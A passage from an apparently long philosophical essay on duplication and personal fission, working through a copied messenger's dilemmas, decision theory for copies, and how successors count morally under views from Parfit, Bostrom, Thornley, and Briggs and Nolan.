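This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they could have been. A woman who cares only about how many coins she gets should claim. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the other shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other claims. Both women can work this out, so both claim and leave with one coin each.

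The messenger in the hole would have wanted them to share. If she adds up what her successors get, two offers to share are worth 6, a single claim 5 and two claims 2. If she averages, they are worth 3, 2.5 and 1. Both rules must rank the outcomes the same way here, because there are two women whatever they tell the paymaster, so the average is always half the total.

Both rules, however, count the women equally. If the messenger gives weight *a* to the woman from outside and *b* to the woman from the hole, then sharing by both is worth 3*a* + 3*b*, and a claim by the woman from the hole alone is worth 5*b*. The lone claim is better if *b* is more than 1.5 times *a*, which means the woman from the hole has over 60% of the messenger's concern. A messenger who identifies with her old body would like the woman from the hole to claim and the duplicate to share, but the duplicate is unlikely to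 agree.

### Successors who divide again

Ross describes a sequence of splits in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. According to Gustafsson and Kosonen, this result follows from some compelling assumptions about how to combine the interests of a person's successors. This might be a reason to doubt the assumptions.

A simpler example, not Ross's, shows how successive splits can lead to trouble. A woman divides into Lefty and Righty, and tomorrow each of them will divide again. Tonight, each can press a button that gives each of her own successors an extra year of good life but takes two years from each of the other's. Pressing is worth two years to Lefty if she adds up her successors' lives, or one year if she averages them, whatever Righty does. The same is true for Righty. But if both press, all four final successors lose a year. If the original woman counted all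 four equally, she would have wanted neither Lefty nor Righty to press.

Gustafsson and Kosonen don't regard this sort of problem as decisive. They argue that, on any plausible view, Lefty's relation to Righty's future does not contain what matters in survival. If Lefty and Righty then face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone will do worse than they could have done, whichever plausible rule they use to combine their successors' interests. The button example supports this. Whether Lefty and Righty both add or both average, they reach the same bad result because they apply the rule to different people.

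Lefty and Righty both continue the same earlier life, so someone could reply that Lefty should care about Righty's future as another way for that life to go on. But Lefty will never remember what happens to Righty or carry out an intention that Righty forms. Both have links of this kind to the earlier woman, but not to each other. If Lefty still cares about Righty, it is more like caring about a sister than about her own future.

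### Binding both women before the split

The messenger can foresee that her successors may come into conflict. The egoist in the comment on Wei Dai's essay can foresee this too, since copying will make him two people with opposed interests. The commenter concludes that the egoist would want to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

A messenger who can't rewrite her character might use a contract that fines anyone who claims the whole sum. The fine has to be more than 2 coins, because claiming gains a woman 2 coins when the other shares. With a fine of 1.5 coins, a woman who expected the other to share would still claim, and would keep 3.5 coins instead of 3. With a fine of 3, sharing is better whatever the other does, so nobody has to pay.

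The best time to agree on terms is before the split, when nobody can hold out for a better deal. On Noonan's account, two people already share the body before the split, but neither can single herself out, so neither could ask for terms that favoured her.

Whoever breaks the agreement must be fined, even if somebody else made it. Noonan says that on Parfit's view, if people could divide whenever they liked, it would be pointless to punish only the person who had done wrong, because wrongdoers could escape by dividing. He thinks we can avoid this consequence by accepting that two people were there even before the division. A duplicate could similarly try to escape the fine by saying that the woman who signed the contract has ceased to exist or is still down a hole.

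There is also nobody at the bottom of the hole to enforce a contract, but the messenger can promise to share before she is copied, and both women will remember promising. They will share if breaking her word would bother each of them more than losing two coins. The wish to keep one's own word is self-regarding, but each woman can fulfil hers without taking anything from the other. The promise fails if the duplicate decides that somebody else made it. A resolution is weaker still, because the duplicate inherits both the resolution and the intelligence to see that she would gain by breaking it.

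A commenter on Wei Dai's 2023 essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* claims that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and irrational not to. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a method of settling on policies in advance.) The commenter compares rival copies to a person who discounts the future hyperbolically, valuing immediate rewards so highly that she switches off the alarm she set for six. Different versions of her want different things, and the commenter thinks rational agents should be able to negotiate until they agree.

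This is good advice for a messenger who cares about both her successors. But a messenger who cares only about her old body has no reason to make the woman below care about the duplicate, although she would gladly make the duplicate care about the woman below. The comparison with oversleeping also fails after the split, because a woman who oversleeps has to live through the rest of the day she has spoiled, while the duplicate never has to spend another minute in the hole. And the woman below may be unable to negotiate, because she may have nothing the duplicate wants.

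Commitments that the women make after the split can do harm. Suppose both want the messenger's old house. If they compromise, each gets something worth 3. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they get nothing. A woman who proves that she has bound herself to insist will get 5, because the other then does better by yielding. But if each binds herself before hearing from the other, both get nothing. Wei Dai lists *commitment races* among the problems that nobody has definitively solved.

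### Relying on their likeness

If the women are still exactly alike when the paymaster questions them, they may not need a contract. Suppose they wake in identical tents, and neither knows which one she is. If identical copies choose alike, as in Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory, each is in effect choosing between 3 coins if she shares and 1 if she claims, so even a selfish woman should share, though a causal decision theorist would still claim.

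The likeness doesn't have to be perfect. Let k be the chance that the other woman makes the same choice, whichever choice it is. Sharing is then worth 3k, and claiming is worth:

k + 5(1 − k) = 5 − 4k

Sharing is better if k is above 5/7, or about 71%. If k is 90%, sharing is worth 2.7 coins and claiming is worth 1.4. If the two choices are unrelated and k is 50%, sharing is worth 1.5 coins and claiming is worth 3.

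The women become less alike as soon as they open their eyes. By the time they reach the paymaster, one has run through the woods, met the general and eaten supper, while the other has spent two nights in a hole. Each can now find reasons that apply only to her, since the duplicate did the running and the other woman suffered in the hole. Once they are deciding for different reasons, neither can assume the other will do as she does.

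Wei Dai imagines a few causal decision theorists in a crowd of people who cooperate because they expect others to reason as they do. Everyone plays the prisoner's dilemma once with a random partner, without knowing which type the partner is. The causal decision theorists do better. For example, if the lever has made 99 duplicates, and 90 of the 100 women share while ten have drifted into claiming, a woman who shares gets about 2.7 coins on average and a woman who claims gets about 4.6.

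If the 90 all decide alike, they are still right to share, since every woman would get only 1 coin if they all switched. But a woman does better as one of the ten. One commenter doesn't think this is a serious problem for people who cooperate, because anyone gains when others wrongly believe her choices will match theirs.

Being alike doesn't help in the rope case, because the duplicate has to decide whether to go back and the woman below has no matching decision to make. She may reason exactly as the duplicate does and correctly conclude that she would go home in the duplicate's place.

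### One policy for both women

Updateless decision theory offers a way to deal with such one-sided choices. A person chooses a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation she might be in, rather than a single act. She picks the policy that looks best from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know which situation is hers, and she sticks to it when she finds out. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes Wei Dai's idea with the words "You're all your copies at once."

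Suppose that taking the rope back lowers the duplicate's outcome by 10, in the units of the earlier model, and raises the outcome for the woman below from −20 to 40. With half weights, a policy of returning is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 10 = 25 more than a policy of going home, and with full weights it is worth 50 more. An updateless duplicate will therefore go back, although by then the trip only makes her own outcome worse.

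The theory implies the same kind of choice in a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging. Someone who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for 10 coins. If it lands heads, he gives you 100, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying can't bring you anything. But a policy of paying gains you 45 coins on average, so under updateless decision theory you should still pay after seeing tails. Like the duplicate with the rope, you would accept a loss that benefits only someone in the other situation.

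A policy can also assign the two women different choices. Suppose the paymaster raises the reward for a lone claim from 5 coins to 7. A messenger who adds up her successors' coins now prefers one of them to claim and the other to share, since 7 is more than 6. Women who always choose alike can't do this, but under a policy the woman from outside can claim while the woman from the hole shares. The woman from the hole then leaves with nothing, and she has to agree to this in her own tent.

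A selfish woman may well ask why she should do what she was made for. In his 2023 essay, Wei Dai describes self-regarding values as not *reflectively consistent*, which roughly means that someone who had them would want to change them. Updateless decision theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has no such values. It ranks whole histories of the world, and nothing in such a history marks one of the two women as "me". The messenger may still care more about one woman than the other, but both successors have to keep the same weights. If they do, they agree about what to aim for. Wei Dai notes that humans seem to have self-regarding values, and leaves open what to do about it.

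The theory is also hard to apply, because it assumes that an agent can inspect its own program and work out mathematically which other agents will decide as it does. The messenger can't inspect her own mind this way, so she can't calculate how far the duplicate's thinking will have drifted by supper.

The earlier essay also suggests that people might undo the changes that made them selfish. The duplicate could decide that seeing the sky should not have stopped her caring about the woman below, and go back to her earlier values. If she rewound them to the moment before the lever, she would recover the messenger's concern for both women, but she has no obvious reason to stop there. If she began life caring about everyone and rewound her values to before her first observation, she would not be selfish at all. If she instead froze her current values, she would never go back for the woman below.

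### What a deserter costs

Let f be the chance that the duplicate deserts and goes home instead of to the general. In the break-even model, this has the same effect as a chance f that the duplicate forgets the message, and reduces the lever's value by fV. If the message is worth 100, each 10 percentage points of risk reduces the lever's value by 10 and lowers the break-even probability by about 6 percentage points, whatever weights the messenger uses.

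This assumes that the messenger herself would never desert. But if she climbs out on the wires, she will have the same character as the duplicate and many of the same temptations. If she too would go home with chance f, the climb is worth:

p((1 − f)V + s) − (1 − p)L

The table gives the break-even probabilities for f = 0.2.

| How the messenger counts the two women | Nobody deserts | Only the duplicate might | Either might |
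|---|---|---|---|
| Only the woman in the old body | 0.625 | 0.5 | about 0.57 |
| Half weight for each | 0.8125 | 0.6875 | about 0.79 |
| Full weight for each | 0.875 | 0.75 | about 0.86 |

If a messenger cares only about the message, a risk of desertion that is the same for her and her duplicate makes no difference to her choice, just as the chance that the general had moved his camp made none. She needs to worry only about temptations that the duplicate alone would face. For example, the army might refuse to pay a copy, or the duplicate might decide that the oath of service binds only the original. If the duplicate would desert 20% of the time and the messenger 10%, the messenger should climb if her chance of getting out is above 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

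The duplicate might also deliver the message and then go home without bringing a rope. Let f now be the chance of that, and ignore any loss from the hours of waiting or the trip. The lever is then worth fb(s + L) less than it would be with a certain rescue, or 60fb less with our numbers. For a messenger who cares only about her old body, the lever is worth 140 if the duplicate is sure to return, as much as a climb that can't fail. If the duplicate is equally likely to return or go home, the lever is worth 110, and the break-even probability is about 81%. If the duplicate is sure to go home, the break-even probability falls back to 62.5%.

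This messenger has the most to gain from a rope and the least reason to expect one, because the duplicate has inherited her habit of caring only about her own body, which for the duplicate is the one outside the hole.

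## What is owed to the copies, and how they count

So far, this report has counted the woman at the bottom of the hole only as much as the messenger cares about her. But pulling the lever might wrong her even if the messenger gives her no weight. The reader who found the loophole in *Duplication versus probability* had a similar worry, and wanted to avoid any plan that required a version of the messenger to die.

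Suppose nobody will ever come for a woman who stays in the hole. If the messenger pulls the lever, one woman certainly dies and one certainly lives. If she tries the climb, which has a 50% chance of success, the expected numbers of deaths and survivors are both one half. She should therefore climb if the aim is as few deaths as possible, but pull the lever if the aim is as many survivors as possible. In an ordinary rescue these aims favour the same choice, because each extra survivor means one fewer death. Here they conflict because the lever adds a survivor without taking anybody out of the hole.

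### Did she agree to this?

The woman below remembers deciding to pull the lever. If a person goes where her body goes, she is the messenger, and she has little to complain about. She was already in the hole, and she chose to give up a chance of getting out, as soldiers sometimes do for their army. With the earlier values of 40 for being outside and −20 for being in the hole, that chance was worth 30 to her.

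Now suppose the machine is reversed, so that it lifts the messenger out and builds the duplicate at the bottom. The result looks the same: one woman is free, one is trapped, and both remember pulling the lever. But the trapped woman is now only a few seconds old. She remembers agreeing to this, but on the bodily view somebody else agreed and then walked away. The reversed lever rescues the messenger by creating a victim, while the original lever does neither.

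A follower of Parfit will see no important difference between the two machines, since both women are psychologically continuous with the messenger in either case. But this doesn't show that the messenger can consent for both of them. The women are separate people, like Lefty and Righty in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, where tickling one would not make the other laugh. A patient who agrees to a painful operation both suffers and recovers, whereas here one woman suffers and the other goes free.

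Someone could avoid this problem by claiming that the original person and both successors are one person. But as Thornley (2024) points out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, we might then have to agree that harming Lefty to benefit Righty is no more troubling than harming a woman on Monday to benefit her on Tuesday, which is hard to accept.

Patients can also withdraw their consent and tell the surgeon to stop. The woman below may change her mind as soon as she opens her eyes, but by then the machinery is gone. Her earlier agreement may excuse the messenger for pulling the lever, but it doesn't excuse the duplicate for leaving her there. Anyone who knows where a person is trapped and could free her with a rope ought to do so. The duplicate and the general have another reason to free her, since both gained from what she gave up.

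A newly made woman in the hole might have an even stronger claim. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider computer minds that are mature from the start and could live for a long time, but are soon deleted to make room for newer ones. If dying young is a great loss, or is unfair when others live long lives, such minds may have an especially strong claim to whatever they need to stay alive. By the same reasoning, a duplicate who is a few hours old should get the rope before a messenger who has already lived for forty years. But Shulman and Bostrom also note that an exact copy may be another instance of the original person rather than a new one, in which case the woman in the hole has had those forty years too. Her basic claim to a rope can't depend on which is true, because she is just as thirsty either way.

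### A hundred copies of one world

The two women begin to differ when they open their eyes. If copies never differ, it is less clear that having more of them matters.

In Wei Dai's essay *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a being called Omega tells you that you and all other humans live in a computer simulation. A hundred identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. They don't communicate, but they all started from the same data, follow the same fixed rules, and will almost certainly stay in step until the universe ends. The organisation that maintains them has nearly run out of money and has two options:

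- **A.** Shut down 99 copies immediately and maintain the last one until the universe ends.
- **B.** Bet the remaining money at fair odds of 99 to 1. If the organisation wins, it can keep all 100 copies running. If it loses, it must shut them all down.

The organisation follows a version of utilitarianism and is indifferent, so Omega lets you choose. Under either option, the expected number of surviving copies is one, and your own copy has a 1% chance of surviving, but only A guarantees that some copy survives. Wei Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. He uses the term "identical copy immortality" for the underlying intuition that extra identical copies add little value, and that destroying some of them does little harm as long as one lives on.

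One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary caution, since cautious people prefer a sure gain to a 1% chance of a hundred times as much. But people are cautious with money because the first $100 is worth more to them than the last. Another commenter replied that we would still have to explain why the first copy of a world is worth more than the hundredth.

A different commenter thought the preference was self-interested and that an impartial utilitarian would be indifferent. But a person who cares specially about her own copy has no reason to choose A, because that copy's chance is 1% either way. Self-interest favours A only if she thinks any surviving copy is as good as herself.

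Other commenters thought copies in lockstep add nothing, because a mind can't notice whether it has 99 doubles or none. One imagined a teleporter that sends 50 copies of a traveller as a precaution and deletes 49 after a safe arrival, and didn't regard this as killing the traveller 49 times. But nobody inside the 100 simulations would notice if they all stopped in an instant, and few people would conclude that stopping them didn't matter.

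One reader firmly preferred B because A makes 99 deaths certain, while B might save everyone. The reader also thought that people who chose A would each secretly hope to be in the surviving copy, and that it was nobler to take the gamble together.

Another commenter supposed that somebody else was running 50 more copies and was sure to keep them going. If all that matters is that some copy survives, the organisation could choose A or B, or switch off all its servers and spend the money on a good time. The commenter still thought the last option was worse than the other two, and concluded that indifference between A and B is counterintuitive but not wrong. Anyone who agrees that the last option is worse must give the extra copies some value of their own.

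### One pain or two?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two experiences, and *Unification* that there is one. Bostrom argues for Duplication, and sets aside the question of how many people there are.

Suppose somebody plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so we can't object to making it on the grounds that it will suffer. Torturing someone would also cause no pain if another brain elsewhere were already in the state the torture would produce. Bostrom finds this far-fetched.

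Unification would have even stranger consequences if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did. If Unification were true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because all possible experiences would exist anyway.

Bostrom argues that if Unification is true, we would also find it hard to learn from observation. Physicists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 kelvin. If Duplication is true, correct readings far outnumber mistaken ones, which gives us a reason to trust ours. Unification removes that reason, because each possible experience of taking a reading occurs exactly once, so mistaken readings are just as common as correct ones.

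Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals while surgeons swap them piece by piece. If you are one of these brains, you don't cross the table at any one moment, yet by the end you are on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there were two streams of experience throughout, one at each end of the table.

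The number of experiences need not be a whole number. Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer could be conscious, and imagines splitting one lengthwise by sliding insulation down the middle of every wire and then pulling the halves apart. He thinks the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on the halves would respond separately if they received different signals. Insulating only part of the machine would duplicate only part of the experience.

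Someone can accept Duplication and still prefer option A. Wei Dai asks in the comments whether two identical streams of experience might exist but not be twice as valuable as one. This position is coherent, but it too has a problem if the universe is infinite. If a happy life adds little value when an identical one already exists, nobody in an infinite universe can add much value by creating happiness. Someone in the discussion suggested that the intuition applies only to copies that are fairly close together, but it's hard to see why a life should be more valuable because its double is farther away. The position is also much less attractive for suffering, since it implies that the hundredth identical torture does hardly any harm.

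Whether Duplication is true matters for anyone who keeps conscious backups running in lockstep, but it affects the messenger only for the few seconds when both women have their eyes closed. During that time, there are two headaches if Duplication is true and one shared headache if it isn't.

### When copies drift apart

In a comment on Wei Dai's essay, Armstrong suggests a way for copies to count more as they become less alike. Let D be a measure of how different two people are, such as how much information we would need to describe one of them given a description of the other. The second person adds D to the moral count if D is below 1, and adds 1 otherwise. Two copies with a difference of 0.01 count as 1.01 people, and two strangers count as two.

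The ceiling at 1 stops eccentric people from counting for more than ordinary ones. The gradual rise below it keeps one stray thought in one copy from doubling the population. Another commenter objected that any threshold would be arbitrary, but people just below this one have almost the same weight as people just above it.

The rule works badly for the woman in the hole, because what we owe her seems to depend more on how much she suffers than on how much she has changed. She and the duplicate share a lifetime of memories, and it takes little information to describe two days of thirst in the dark, so under the rule she might count as only a small fraction of an extra person when she most needs help.

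### Are successors extra people?

If both women count fully, does the duplicate's future happiness give anyone a moral reason to create her? Many people believe we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create extra happy people. Theories that support this belief are called *person-affecting views*. On these views, how much someone's welfare matters depends on such things as whether she exists now, or would exist whatever we chose.

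Thornley uses fission to construct a dilemma for these views. Anna can live a life worth 80 and then die. Alternatively, she can live a shorter stretch worth 70, after which surgeons split her into Lefty and Righty, who will each have a life worth 100.

If Lefty and Righty are extra people, their happiness can't give us a duty to split Anna, and the stricter person-affecting views forbid splitting her because she gets 70 instead of 80. But if Anna's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in survival, splitting is better for her. The stricter views would then require an outcome that is better for nobody, although their original appeal was their focus on what is good for people.

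It would be arbitrary to treat only Lefty or only Righty as extra, since they may be exactly alike. A natural compromise is to count each at half value. Thornley tests this with another set of options:

| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty | Total with half value for each successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

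Split B seems better for Anna than No Split, for much the same reason Gustafsson and Kosonen gave. With Lefty alone she would have 10 + 90 = 100, and a second good successor shouldn't reduce that. Split C seems better for her than Split B, because her successors have more welfare in total and share it equally. So Split C should be better for Anna than No Split, but counting each successor at half value ranks it ten points lower.

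The remaining possibility is that neither successor is extra. Person-affecting views then face the problems their supporters hoped to avoid. If we add up welfare and must do whatever is best, the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion becomes what Thornley calls Repugnant Fission, a duty to split happy people into vast numbers of successors with lives barely worth living. We would also sometimes have to create a happy successor for one person instead of relieving another person's suffering. And if humans divided like amoebae, everyone alive might have to give up nearly everything that made their lives good for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long future full of successors.

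A commenter on a summary of Thornley's paper proposed counting only the best-off successor when all the successors' lives are at least neutral. No Split is then worth 80, Split B 100 and Split C 70, so we should choose Split B. The commenter also suggested giving the best-off successor full weight, the next a smaller weight *r*, the one after that *r*², and so on. If *r* is a half, the three options are worth 80, 105 and 100. However many successors there are, their combined worth can't then be more than twice that of the best-off one, which rules out Repugnant Fission. The drawback is that a person's happiness counts for less merely because someone else is happier.

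The same commenter thought Repugnant Fission wasn't so bad, because it is worse for nobody. It resembles exchanging a fairly long, wonderful life for an extremely long one that is barely worth living. Thornley points out that each of the many successors is fully connected to somebody who could have had a wonderful life instead. Thornley's argument seems better, because nobody gets to live the combined lives of a thousand successors, whereas a person with a very long, dull life lives all of it.

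The dilemma is most serious for successors like Lefty and Righty, who have parts of Anna's brain. Someone who thinks a replica lacks what matters in survival can avoid the dilemma by treating the woman outside the hole as an extra person.

### A hundred claims on one pie

On Lewis's multiple-occupancy view, the additional people already share the body before the surgery. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) argue that this view leads to absurd results if we aim to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare.

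Six diners will share a cherry pie. The first sixth gives a diner 32 units of enjoyment, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. Equal shares produce the most total enjoyment. One diner then announces that doctors will divide him into a hundred people next week. On the multiple occupancy view, a hundred people already share his body.

If the other five give him their slices, they lose 5 × 32 = 160 units. Each of the hundred gains 63 − 32 = 31, or 3,100 in total, so he should have the whole pie. Maximizing the average instead of the total leads to the same conclusion, because the average for all 105 people rises from 32 to 60. The conclusion also holds if the hundred have forgotten the pie by the time they part.

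Multiple occupancy can also make a harmful operation look like a duty. Suppose a patient who has had a happy life has a week to live. A machine could divide her, but her successors would suffer so much pain that each of their lives, counted from birth, would be only slightly more than half as good as hers would have been. If her life is worth 100 and each of theirs is worth 51, the total rises to 102. A second round might produce four lives worth 26 each, for a total of 104. By this count, the doctor should keep dividing her, even though each successor would arguably have been better off without the operation.

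Lewis himself counted people who share a body as one for as long as they share it, and by his method there are only six diners. Briggs and Nolan reply that this measures welfare at one moment, but someone who wants to make the world better should consider all times.

They think it is more promising to measure the welfare of momentary stages of people than of whole people. The diner's enjoyment then counts once, because there is only one set of stages at the table. But a life that gets steadily better then seems to be worth no more than the same life in reverse, and many people think the improving life is better. A defender could deny that the improving life is better, or say that how good a moment is depends partly on what comes before and after it.

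One could also reject multiple occupancy, stop maximizing welfare or accept that the diner deserves the pie. Briggs and Nolan compare the last reply to earlier arguments that slaves and women counted as much as anyone else, which many people had also found hard to believe. But an enslaved person has her own pains and pleasures, whereas the hundred diners seem to share a single pleasure until the operation. The comparison would work only if the diners had a hundred separate streams of consciousness, as Mills supposed for people who share a body. Measuring stages seems the best solution for anyone who wants to keep both multiple occupancy and welfare maximization.

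### Late laundry and an ambush

How much these disagreements matter to the messenger depends on her message. Suppose it is either that the general's laundry will be a day late (worth 0) or that the enemy has prepared an ambush (worth 100). As before, the climb has a 50% chance of success, being outside is worth 40 and the hole is worth −20. Suppose also that her life before the fall was worth 200.

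| How we count the women | Laundry: lever | Laundry: climb | Ambush: lever | Ambush: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count fully from now on | 20 | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| The woman outside is an extra person | −20 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Two people shared the messenger's past, and we add up whole lives | 220 | 10 | 320 | 60 |

The first row applies to anyone who adds up everybody's welfare, and to a person-affecting view on which neither woman is extra. In the second row, the duplicate's happiness doesn't count, but the soldiers still do because they exist whatever the messenger does. The third row leaves out one copy of the messenger's past because that copy would exist anyway. Pulling the lever adds a second copy of that past, so her happy childhood becomes a reason to pull it, which is as hard to believe as the diner's claim to the pie.

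All three methods favour the lever when the message is vital. When it is trivial, only the second favours the climb. Under the first method, it is better to make a new woman even to carry news about laundry, because her good life outweighs the other's misery. If the woman below will die slowly instead, and we value that at −60, the first method favours the climb for the laundry (−10, against −20 for the lever) and the lever for the ambush (80, against 40 for the climb). The second method now gives a tie for the ambush, at 40 each, so under that method the lever is better only if the army is worth more than 100.

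These sums leave out consent. With the original lever, a messenger who is the woman below may give up her own chance of escape to warn the army of an ambush, and would merely be foolish to give it up for the laundry. With the reversed lever, she makes another woman and leaves her to die. That would be outrageous for the laundry, but many people would think it justified to warn the army. Someone who believes that we must never create a person in order to sacrifice her will tell the messenger to try the climb, even though the warning then has a 50% chance of never arriving.
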